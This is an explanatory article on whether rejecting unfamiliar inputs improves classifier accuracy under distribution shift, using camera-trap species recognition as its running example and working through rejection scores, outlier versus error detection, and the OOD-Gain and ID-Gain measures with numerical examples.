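# Measuring whether rejecting outliers improves accuracy under distribution shift

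## Rejection rules and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a species. Its accuracy is the fraction of inputs it classifies correctly. Accuracy often falls when inputs come from a different source than the training data. One common safeguard is a rule that withholds the answer whenever an input looks unfamiliar, but this leaves more work for somebody else and may not improve accuracy much.

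Biologists, for example, monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, and use a classifier to sort the images by species. Suppose a team has trained its classifier on images from ten cameras and now installs an eleventh at a new site. The classifier can name a species for every new image, or it can leave only the strangest-looking ones to a biologist and name a species for the rest.

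In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much worse a classifier that answers every image can do at new locations. They took 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on ten of the cameras. They tested it on images those ten cameras took on other days and on images from nine new cameras. On frames with an animal in them, the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones. The two groups of cameras had a similar mix of species overall, and Beery and colleagues thought the mix was unlikely to explain the increase in errors. The scenery around the animal didn't fully explain it either. When they trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new cameras was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones.

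In-distribution data come from the same sources as the training data. Here, that means any image from the ten training cameras, including images the classifier has not yet processed. The shifted domain, written "OOD" (out-of-distribution) in formulas, is the source, unseen in training, on which the classifier has to work. In this case it consists of the nine other cameras.

Newer models have helped but have not solved the problem. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, which can classify over 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps without site-specific training. Its accuracy passed 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162, even though they gave it a list of the species to expect at each camera. They write that predicting whether a new camera will be easy is still an open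 question. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, attributes the problem to models that "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". For this reason, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing a model on images from unseen sites, rather than a random sample from the old ones, before relying on it in the field.

### What can change at a new site

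Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, but the classes and the correct label for any given image stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned from photographs of cats and now has to recognise cats in paintings. The nine new cameras in the American Southwest are another example, where the animals are still coyotes and bobcats but the backgrounds differ. Jeon and colleagues found that even a fixed camera's images change a good deal over the months because of seasons, weather and plant growth.

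Rejecting unfamiliar inputs does not protect against a change in the relation between input and label, where the same image has one correct label in the training data and another in the new data. Labelling practices can cause this. Beery and colleagues point out that Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of over three million camera-trap images, sometimes gives a single species label to as many as ten frames although the animal appears in only a few of them. A classifier trained on frame-by-frame labels would call a frame without the animal "empty", which would count as an error under the Serengeti label. A rule that uses only the image and the classifier cannot detect this problem, because the image is the same under either labelling practice.

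The new source may also contain unknown classes, such as a species that was not on the training list. The classifier can only choose from its list, so any answer it gives for that species is wrong. Heng and Soh call this semantic shift. Liang, Peng and Sun call it label shift in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), but other researchers more often use that term for a change in how common the known classes are.

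A closed-world test contains only classes known from training, while an open-world test also contains unknown ones. Beery, Van Horn and Perona deliberately kept their cameras within one region, which made their test closed-world. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes an open-world test, with a new region and species absent from training. In practice, moving a classifier to a new region tends to change both the backgrounds and the species, and Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, blame both for losses of accuracy that are sometimes catastrophic. In a closed-world test, a rejection rule may lose a correct answer whenever it withholds an image, because the classifier might have got that image right, but it loses none by withholding an answer on an unknown species in an open-world test.

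### Testing on a source left out of training

Domain generalization experiments imitate the move to a new site using existing data. Researchers collect labelled data from several sources, called domains, train a classifier on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They then repeat this with a different domain left out. The classifier gets no data from the test domain beforehand, not even unlabelled data, whereas domain adaptation allows unlabelled examples from that domain during training.

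Müller, Radev and colleagues used this design to study rejection in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023). They built 32 tasks from six image collections. One collection, PACS, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In one PACS task, a classifier trained on photos, art paintings and sketches has to recognise the same kinds of object in cartoons. Another collection comes from the camera-trap images of Beery, Van Horn and Perona.

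For each task, Müller and colleagues divided the in-distribution data into three parts: a training set for the classifier, a validation set for tuning and for choosing the rejection rule's cut-off, and a test set, used for nothing else, for measuring accuracy on familiar data. They used the left-out domain only for the final measurement, because a team at a new camera site has no labelled images from that site with which to choose a cut-off. Most of the tests were closed-world, but for 16 of the domains they also made open-world versions by adding up to 25% images of unknown classes.

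### A score and a threshold

A rejection rule consists of a rejection score and a threshold. Each input gets a score, which is higher when the classifier is less likely to be reliable on that input. The classifier answers inputs that score at or below the threshold and withholds its answer on the rest. The answered inputs form the accepted set, and their share of the dataset is the coverage. Müller and colleagues call the rejection score an "incompetence score". Heng and Soh, and also Liang and colleagues, use confidence scores, which are higher when the classifier is more likely to be reliable, and accept inputs above the threshold. Negating a confidence score converts it to a rejection score.

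One common way to set the threshold needs no data from the new site. The team scores its in-distribution validation images and takes the value that 95% of the scores do not exceed. With 1,000 validation images, this is the 950th-lowest score. Images that score above the threshold get no answer, so the rule rejects about 5% of in-distribution images. Its effect on images from the new site depends on the shift.

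A simple feature-based score is the distance to the nearest training example. In the layer just before its outputs, a neural network has turned the image into a long list of numbers, the image's features, and images that are alike to the network have similar features. Scoring works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its features.
2. Run the new image through the network to get its features.
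3. Compute the distance from these to each stored list, and take the smallest as the rejection score.

For example, suppose each image has two features, and the two training images are at (1, 2) and (5, 5). A new image at (2, 2) is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour, and a new image at (9, 8) is at distance 5. With a threshold of 3, the classifier answers on the first new image and withholds its answer on the second. Deep-KNN, the score of this type that Müller and colleagues tested, uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, for a fixed k. When k is greater than 1, a single unusual training image cannot make an unusual input look familiar.

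Maximum softmax probability is an output-based score and does not use the features. For each class the network produces a raw number called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over all classes, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The largest is the maximum softmax probability, and one minus it can be the rejection score. If the logits for coyote, bobcat and rabbit are 4, 1 and 0, coyote gets a probability of about 0.94 and the rejection score is 0.06. If the logits for another image are 2, 1.5 and 1, coyote is still the most probable class, but its probability is only 0.51, so the score is 0.49. A threshold of 0.4 accepts the first prediction and rejects the second.

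This score takes little compute and doesn't require access to the training data, which Liang and colleagues consider an advantage in fields such as healthcare and finance, where privacy rules prevent access to those data. But the score depends on the scale of the logits, a defect they examine at length. Doubling the logits of the doubtful image to 4, 3 and 2 doesn't change the ranking of the classes, yet it raises coyote's probability to 0.67, and the image now passes the same threshold. Unknown species are also a difficulty, because the probabilities of the known classes must add up to one whatever animal is in the picture.

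The comparisons also include density-based and reconstruction-based scores. Density-based scores use a statistical distribution fitted to the training features, such as a mixture of bell curves, and are high when the new image's features are improbable under that distribution. Reconstruction-based scores compress the new image's features with a method fitted to the training data, rebuild them, and measure the error. Some scores fit more than one family, such as ViM (virtual-logit matching), which uses both features and outputs. Müller and colleagues group it with the feature-based scores.

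They illustrate the procedure on PACS, with cartoons as the left-out domain and Deep-KNN as the score. The classifier got all nine cartoons with very low scores right, but only two of the nine with very high scores. These examples come from the two ends of the ranking, where a useful score should do well, and most inputs lie in between.

### From character readers to neural networks

The reject option began with machines that read printed digits. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine reading cheques and other business documents should reject a character as too ambiguous. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome, with a larger loss for a misreading than for a rejection, and a larger loss for a rejection than for a correct reading. Some misreadings could have larger losses than others, since taking a four for a nine may do more harm than taking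 it for an asterisk. Chow's second paper, in 1970, treated all errors alike, which gave a simple rule. The machine rejects a character if the probability of the most likely class, given the image, is below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from an error. If the loss is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a rejection and 10 for an error, then *t* is 0.1 and the machine rejects whenever the most likely class has a probability below 0.9. Chow also noted that the number of errors usually falls by less than the number of rejections rises, because the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

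Chow's rule is optimal if it uses the true probabilities. Rejecting by maximum softmax probability is in effect the same rule, using a network's estimates instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities are enough to make the rule suboptimal. We should expect such errors at a new camera site, because the network was trained on images from other places.

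El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. They described its central problem as a trade-off between coverage and selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. This framing removes the need to assign a loss to each outcome. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, one can instead set a ceiling on selective risk and answer as many inputs as the ceiling allows. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks. Their method takes a trained network and a user-chosen limit on risk, then constructs a rule that meets the limit with high probability.

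Liang and colleagues and Heng and Soh both observe that most of this work assumed that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. A new camera site breaks that assumption. Research on out-of-distribution detection had produced many scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Müller and colleagues knew of no extensive study that had tried them on domain generalization tasks. They ran nine scores with nine classifiers on their 32 tasks, 2,592 experiments in all, and proposed three criteria for interpreting the results together.

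The criteria measure whether withholding answers makes a classifier more reliable on images from a new site, and how many images go unanswered as a result. OOD-Gain is the classifier's accuracy on the new-site images it answers minus its accuracy if it answered all of them. ID-Gain is its accuracy on those answered images minus its accuracy on familiar data. Coverage is the share of new-site images it answers.

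## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different targets

Many of the scores that Müller and colleagues tested come from research on outlier detection, which identifies inputs from outside the training source. But a team that installs a rejection rule usually wants fewer wrong answers. That goal calls for error detection, which identifies the inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong.

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier can be right or wrong about it, which makes four cases:

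| Input | Classifier's answer | Outlier detection | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coyote in daylight at a training camera | Coyote (right) | Accept | Accept |
| A bobcat half hidden by brush at a training camera | Coyote (wrong) | Accept | Reject |
| A coyote against new scenery at a new camera | Coyote (right) | Reject | Accept |
| A porcupine, missing from the species list, at a new camera | Bobcat (wrong) | Reject | Reject |

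Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers require different decisions on the hidden bobcat and the coyote at the new camera. A perfect outlier detector would let the bobcat be recorded as a coyote, and it would send the biologist the coyote at the new camera even though the classifier had already identified it correctly.

### The argument for targeting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that outlier detection is only a proxy for error detection, and a poor one. They have self-driving cars, surgical robots and landing drones in mind, and they call a rejection rule a "runtime monitor". Their argument goes as follows:

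1. The purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong predictions before they cause harm.
2. Researchers turned to outlier detection because they expected a network to do well on inputs like its training data and badly on everything else.
3. In fact, networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. Even a perfect outlier detector would therefore discard good answers and let bad ones through.
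4. Nobody can say exactly where familiar inputs end, whereas a prediction on a labelled input is simply right or wrong.
5. A proxy makes sense when the real target is hard to measure. Errors are easy to measure, because researchers have labelled test sets and can run the classifier on them.

They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch.

They illustrate the problem with brightened photographs. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As they increased the brightness in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. At the last step the network still classified one of the cats correctly, although it had misclassified an unaltered photograph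 of a frog. It is hard to say what level of brightness should count as unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues call their preferred target "out-of-model-scope" detection. A classifier's scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly, meaning every input *x* for which its answer *f*(*x*) equals the correct answer Ω(*x*). A perfect monitor rejects everything outside that set. Scope depends on the classifier, so it changes whenever a team retrains or replaces the network, even if the training data stay the same.

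A weakness of this definition is that it counts lucky answers as in scope. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes a network that classifies recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy dropped almost to chance on unfamiliar recordings. With two classes, a large share of its answers were still right, but a doctor has no reason to rely on them. A more sensible target is the probability of error, whether or not the classifier is right in a given case. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a rule should reject the inputs with the highest expected loss to minimise loss on the inputs it accepts.

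### Testing a perfect outlier detector

Guérin and colleagues tested whether the disagreement matters in practice. They took three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar datasets. Three of the nine contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar test images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. They ran two network architectures on each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 scenarios.

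Researchers who knew which images were familiar simulated a perfect outlier detector. They measured its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it rejected, and its precision, the share of its rejections that were errors. On unknown classes, precision was 100% because the classifier cannot be right about them. But median recall was below 93%, so in at least half of these cases the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower on brightened, blurred, pixelated and adversarial images, where the detector also rejected many right answers.

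The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a test has *n* familiar images, of which the classifier gets a fraction *e* wrong, and *m* images of unknown classes, which it always gets wrong. A perfect outlier detector catches *m* of the *m* + *en* errors. If *m* equals *n* and *e* is 10%, it catches 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the errors. With the same *e* but ten familiar images for every unknown one, it catches 50%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, point out that most inputs to a system in use belong to known classes. A benchmark with as many outliers as familiar images can therefore make outlier detection look safer than it would be in use.

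Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, two using features and four using outputs. They tested each pair of monitors for a consistent difference across the 54 scenarios, and the results changed with the target. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input that falls outside them. It had clearly the highest recall when the target was errors, but not when the target was outliers. For the other five monitors, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Finding that threshold requires labelled test data, so the comparison shows the best these five monitors could do, not what a team at a new site should expect.

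### Why good outlier results can hide a useless rule

The usual measure for outlier detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier has a higher rejection score than a random familiar input, with ties counting as half. Suppose two outliers score 0.9 and 0.6 and three familiar inputs score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The outlier scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

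Researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR95), the share of outliers that a rule accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. Neither measure uses the classifier's answers, so a rule can score well on both without making the accepted answers more accurate.

Suppose a team has 1,000 images from its training cameras and 1,000 from a new site, where the classifier gets 600 right. The team compares two rejection scores, accepting images that score low and rejecting those that score high. With either score, it accepts 950 of the familiar images. The first score is good at detecting outliers, so the team accepts only 50 of the new images. But this score is unrelated to whether the classifier is right, so about 30 of those 50 answers are correct. The second score is better at detecting errors. With it, the team accepts 700 new images, and the classifier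 gets 560 of them right.

| | Outlier-detecting score | Error-detecting score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for outliers | 0.95 | 0.625 |
| FPR95 | 5% | 70% |
| New-site images answered | 50 | 700 |
| Accuracy on all new-site images | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answered new-site images | 60% | 80% |

The outlier-detecting score would easily beat the error-detecting score on a standard benchmark. At the new site, however, using it leaves the biologist 950 images to name, including 570 that the classifier had right, and doesn't improve accuracy on the rest. Using the error-detecting score raises accuracy by 20 percentage points and lets the classifier label 14 times as many images.

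Some real scores come close to the first column. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 outlier detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. GRAM, a detector that uses features from many layers of the network, had an average AUROC of about 0.90 for detecting outliers. Its AUROC for separating wrongly from correctly classified familiar images was 0.50, no better than chance. On that second measure, a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.63 and maximum softmax probability 0.85. Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's result as a strength, because an outlier detector should not mistake a difficult familiar image for an unfamiliar one. For a team that wants fewer errors, it is a serious weakness, at least on familiar data, the only kind this comparison covers.

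A detector can also be poor at identifying unfamiliar inputs but still help predict errors. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, found that AUROC for outliers was near chance on average. Yet for every detector it reports, withholding predictions on the highest-scoring inputs typically reduced error more than withholding them at random. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, maximum softmax probability was poor at separating familiar from unfamiliar recordings but still predicted the network's accuracy, except at very high confidence.

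### The best score for each target

Detecting errors and detecting outliers would require different scores even with perfect knowledge of the data. The best rule for errors is Chow's, which rejects an input when its most likely class is not probable enough. Zhu and colleagues and Paplhám and colleagues both explain that the best score for outliers is the density ratio *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*), which compares how common an input like *x* is in the unfamiliar source with how common it is in the familiar one. The ratio doesn't depend on the classifier or on the correct label.

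A simple case has one feature and two equally common classes, normally distributed around −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At 0.1, the more likely class has a probability of only 0.6, so Chow's rule may well reject the input. At 8, that probability is almost exactly 1, so Chow's rule accepts the input. But 8 is six standard deviations from the nearest class centre, so almost no training inputs lie there, and an outlier detector should reject the input if unfamiliar inputs are at all common in that region. Whether the classifier is right at 8 depends on whether the pattern it learned still holds there. The two rules can agree between the classes, since inputs there may be both ambiguous and rare. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is why maximum softmax probability is a reasonable baseline for both targets.

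Their experiments show that the difference can be large. For one network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting errors on familiar images. Energy and ODIN, two scores proposed for outlier detection, reached only 0.77 and 0.69.

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty people. They ranked the methods by how well each identified avoidable loss, the loss beyond what the best possible classifier would incur. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking for outlier detection was 0.18 when the outliers resembled the familiar images and 0.04 when they did not. A method's rank in outlier detection therefore barely predicted its rank in identifying avoidable loss.

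### Accepting what the classifier gets right

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reached a similar position from a disagreement about covariate shift. Some researchers wanted detectors to reject every image in a new style, while others wanted them to accept every such image whose class was known. Averly and Chao make the decision depend on the classifier. The detector should accept an image, familiar or shifted, if the classifier labels it correctly, and reject it otherwise. It should always reject images of unknown classes.

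Both older policies were tested on ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 36.2% of these images correctly. Accepting them all would mean a wrong answer on nearly two thirds, and rejecting them all would discard correct answers on more than a third. CLIP-ResNet-50, a network of similar design trained on more diverse data, classified 60.6% correctly, so rejecting everything would discard even more correct answers.

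Softmax-based rejection at a 95% threshold accepted 71.6% of the ImageNet-R images with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with CLIP-ResNet-50. CLIP-ResNet-50 is worse at outlier detection because it accepts more unfamiliar images, but it also classifies far more of them correctly.

Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images that the classifier gets right, rather than 95% of all familiar images. Wrongly classified images tend to have lower confidence, so this allows a stricter threshold. With ResNet-50, the stricter threshold accepted fewer images of unknown classes for all five scores they tested. Maximum softmax probability was the best score for finding errors on familiar images and generally the best on shifted ones, but no score was clearly best on unknown classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise found that softmax baselines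 widely beat outlier detectors under covariate shift.

They also report that right and wrong answers on shifted images are easier to separate when the classifier is more accurate. Some of this comes from their measure, the F1 score for accepting right answers. A rule that accepts every answer detects no errors, but it has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy *a*, so its F1 is 2*a*/(1 + *a*). On ImageNet-R, that F1 is 0.53 for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for CLIP-ResNet-50.

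### What can be said for detecting outliers

Outlier detection is easier to justify when the main danger is unknown classes, because the two targets then differ only on misclassified familiar images. Averly and Chao note that their measure for unknown classes differs from the conventional one only in the threshold. The two targets are also nearly the same when a shift is so severe that accuracy falls to chance, as it did with the brain recordings.

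Outlier labels are also easier to get. A team at a new camera site knows which images came from the new camera, but it doesn't know which ones the classifier got wrong until a biologist has identified the animals. Errors are only as easy to count as Guérin and colleagues suppose when the dataset is already labelled. If the team replaces its classifier, it can keep the outlier labels but has to work out the error labels again from the new predictions.

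Easily obtained labels do not guarantee a good detector, however. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common scores fail at outlier detection itself. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a feature-based score had an AUROC of only 0.54. Output-based scores have trouble with familiar photographs that contain several objects, because the network's output does not clearly favour one of them. Li, Lu and colleagues want researchers to decide whether they are trying to detect a shift or cope with it. For images from a different hospital, Li, Lu and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that still works to a detector that flags the difference.

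One compromise is to use a separate score for each target. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), Li, Sha and colleagues accept an input only if it passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence in the answer. Adding an outlier score to softmax confidence helped considerably when the outliers were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Their measures count every accepted outlier as a failure, which is correct for unknown classes but would penalise a model for correctly identifying a coyote at a new camera site.

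In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues repeat that monitors should be judged by the errors they detect, but they use categories of unfamiliar input to decide what a test should include. A monitor for a self-driving car might catch the errors that fog causes but miss those that occur when a dog crosses the road and the perception model has no class for dogs. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies.

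## The two accuracy gains

To find out whether a rejection rule makes a classifier more accurate at a new site, a team needs labelled test images from that site and three accuracies. *A*<sub>OOD</sub> is the classifier's accuracy on all images from the shifted domain. *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) is its accuracy on the shifted images accepted at threshold *t*. *A*<sub>ID</sub> is its accuracy on all in-distribution test images, with nothing rejected. The two gains are differences between these accuracies:

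OOD-Gain = *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>OOD</sub>

ID-Gain = *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>ID</sub>

Müller and colleagues defined both gains at the 95% threshold, but the definitions work at any threshold. The gains are measured in percentage points, and higher is better. A positive OOD-Gain means rejection has raised accuracy at the new site. An ID-Gain of zero or more means that, after rejection, the classifier is at least as accurate at the new site as it is on familiar data.

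Suppose a camera-trap classifier gets 90% of familiar test images right. At a new site, the team labels 1,000 images, and the classifier gets 600 right. The team then tries two rules, each with a 95% threshold. Rule F uses a feature-based score and Rule S uses maximum softmax probability.

| | Rule F | Rule S |
|---|---|---|
| New-site images answered | 400 | 850 |
| Right answers among them | 340 | 552 |
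| Coverage | 40% | 85% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 85% | 64.9% |
| Accuracy on rejected images, had the classifier answered | 43.3% | 32% |
| OOD-Gain | +25 | +4.9 |
| ID-Gain | −5 | −25.1 |

Rule F brings the classifier close to its accuracy on familiar images but leaves 600 images to the biologist. Rule S leaves only 150 but hardly improves accuracy.

### Where the gain comes from

Write *A* for the accuracy on all shifted images, *c* for coverage, *a* for the accuracy on accepted images and *r* for the accuracy the classifier would have had on the rejected ones. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the last two:

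*A* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *r*

Subtracting both sides from *a* gives

OOD-Gain = *a* − *A* = (1 − *c*)(*a* − *r*)

The gain is therefore the share of images rejected, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected images. For Rule F this is 0.60 × (85 − 43.3) = 25 points, and for Rule S it is 0.15 × (64.9 − 32) = 4.9 points. Rule F's difference in accuracy is only about a quarter larger (42 points against 33), so most of its advantage in OOD-Gain comes from rejecting four times as many images.

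Rejecting images at random does not improve accuracy on average, because the accepted and rejected images have the same expected accuracy. A single test can show a gain by chance, especially if the accepted set is small. If the team accepted 50 of its 1,000 images at random, the OOD-Gain would differ from zero by more than 7 points about 30% of the time.

Rejection can also lower accuracy, which happens whenever the classifier would have done better on the rejected images than on the accepted ones. Müller and colleagues found this in DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in six styles. With clip art as the left-out domain and a density-based score (a Gaussian mixture), the median OOD-Gain was −2 points at a median coverage of 87%. Dividing this 2-point drop by the rejected share, 0.13, suggests that the classifier was roughly 15 points more accurate on the rejected images than on the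 accepted ones.

### The most a score can gain

Even a score that ranked every right answer ahead of every wrong one could improve accuracy by only a limited amount. Out of *N* images, the classifier gets *AN* right and the rule accepts *cN*.

- If *c* is at most *A*, there are enough right answers to fill the whole accepted set. Accuracy can reach 100%, so the largest possible gain is 1 − *A*.
- If *c* is greater than *A*, the accepted set must contain some wrong answers. The best rule accepts all *AN* right answers, which gives an accuracy of *A*/*c* and a gain of *A*/*c* − *A*, or *A*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

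The smaller of the two expressions is always the one that applies, so the ceiling is

largest possible OOD-Gain = min(1 − *A*, *A*(1 − *c*)/*c*)

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the same limit, written as an accuracy instead of a gain, and call it the perfect-ordering bound. For the classifier at the new site, with *A* at 60%, the ceiling depends on coverage as follows:

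| Coverage | Largest possible OOD-Gain |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2 points |
| 85% | 10.6 points |
| 75% | 20 points |
| 60% or less | 40 points |

A rule that keeps 95% of the new images can raise accuracy by at most about 3 points here, however good its score is, so a small gain at high coverage is weak evidence that the score is poor.

Dividing a rule's gain by its ceiling takes this into account. Rule F achieves 25 of a possible 40 points, or 62.5%. Rule S achieves 4.9 of a possible 10.6, or about 47%. Counting rejected errors gives the same figures. Rule S rejects 150 images, and the classifier had misclassified 102 of them. Random rejection would have caught 60 errors on average and a perfect score would have caught 150, so Rule S catches 42 of the 90 errors available beyond random rejection, again about 47%. Rule F is still better on this measure, but not by the factor of five between the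 raw gains.

The ceiling assumes a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, which may be impossible to compute from the image. Suppose the classifier has a 60% chance of being right on every image, and nothing in the images distinguishes its successes from its failures. The ceiling at 40% coverage is still 40 points, but the average gain from any score computed from the image is zero.

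### From OOD-Gain to ID-Gain

The shift gap is the accuracy the classifier loses by moving to the new domain, before any rejection: *A*<sub>ID</sub> − *A*<sub>OOD</sub>. Adding and subtracting *A*<sub>OOD</sub> in the definition of ID-Gain gives

ID-Gain = (*A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>OOD</sub>) − (*A*<sub>ID</sub> − *A*<sub>OOD</sub>) = OOD-Gain − shift gap

In the example, the shift gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Rule F has an ID-Gain of 25 − 30 = −5 points, and Rule S has an ID-Gain of 4.9 − 30 = −25.1 points.

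To recover its familiar accuracy, a classifier needs an OOD-Gain at least as large as the shift gap. The ceiling limits how many images it can answer while doing so. Accuracy on the accepted set cannot exceed *A*/*c*, so a non-negative ID-Gain requires a coverage of at most *A*<sub>OOD</sub>/*A*<sub>ID</sub>, which here is 60/90, or two thirds. Rule S accepted 85% of the new images, so no score could have given it a non-negative ID-Gain at that coverage. Rule F's coverage of 40% was low enough, but its accuracy was still 5 points below the familiar accuracy.

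For one classifier on one domain, the shift gap does not depend on which rule the team uses. The two gains therefore always rank rules in the same order, so leading on both is no stronger evidence for a rule than leading on one. ID-Gain differs only in its zero point, which makes its sign show whether the classifier has recovered its accuracy on familiar data.

Published summaries that report medians can rank outlier scores differently by OOD-Gain and ID-Gain, even though averages over the same experiments would give identical rankings. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, Müller and colleagues report a higher median OOD-Gain for maximum logit than for maximum softmax probability (9 points against 8), but a lower median ID-Gain (−13 against −12). These medians are taken over several domains and classifiers, and the median of a difference is generally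 not the difference of the medians.

The two gains can rank sites differently when the domain changes. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on familiar images, and rejecting images raises its accuracy from 50% to 70% at one site and from 85% to 90% at another. OOD-Gain is larger at the first site, 20 points against 5. But ID-Gain is −20 points at the first site and zero at the second, so only at the second would a biologist get the accuracy the classifier has on familiar images.

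Comparing classifiers is harder because *A*<sub>ID</sub> also changes. One classifier might have 95% accuracy on familiar images and 88% on accepted new ones, for an ID-Gain of −7 points. Another might have 80% on both, for an ID-Gain of zero. The second has the better ID-Gain only because it is less accurate on familiar images. A biologist would prefer the first if coverage were equal, which is a reason to look at *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) as well as the differences.

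### What "ID-Gain" means, and which baseline to use

ID-Gain concerns the new site, although its name is easy to misread as the accuracy that rejection adds on in-distribution data. That added accuracy is *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>ID</sub>, where *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*) is the accuracy on accepted familiar images. Suppose Rule F accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar test images and the classifier gets 874 of those right, or 92%. Rejection has then added 2 points on familiar data, while the ID-Gain is −5.

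Müller and colleagues use "ID-Gain" in their main text but call the same quantity "ID-Gap" in the detailed tables of their appendix. The name "ID-Gap" can mislead because people usually want a gap to be small, while here +13 is better than zero. It is also easy to confuse with the shift gap, which has the opposite sign and does not involve rejection. If a rule accepts everything, ID-Gain equals minus the shift gap.

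ID-Gain also compares unlike groups. On the new domain it counts only the images that passed the threshold, but on familiar data it counts all of them, including the doubtful ones that the rule would have rejected. An even comparison would apply the threshold to both and use *A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*). For Rule F this is 85 − 92 = −7 points. The two versions differ by exactly what rejection adds on familiar data:

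ID-Gain = (*A*<sub>OOD</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*)) + (*A*<sub>ID</sub>(*t*) − *A*<sub>ID</sub>)

or −5 = −7 + 2 for Rule F. An ID-Gain of zero can therefore go together with accepted answers that are less accurate at the new site than at the old ones.

The discrepancy is never large at the 95% threshold. When a rule accepts 95% of familiar data, the ceiling on the accuracy gain there is 5 points, or 4.7 for a classifier that starts at 90% accuracy. The choice of baseline matters more at a much stricter threshold. A rule that accepts only half of the familiar images could raise the same classifier's accuracy on familiar data by as much as 10 points.

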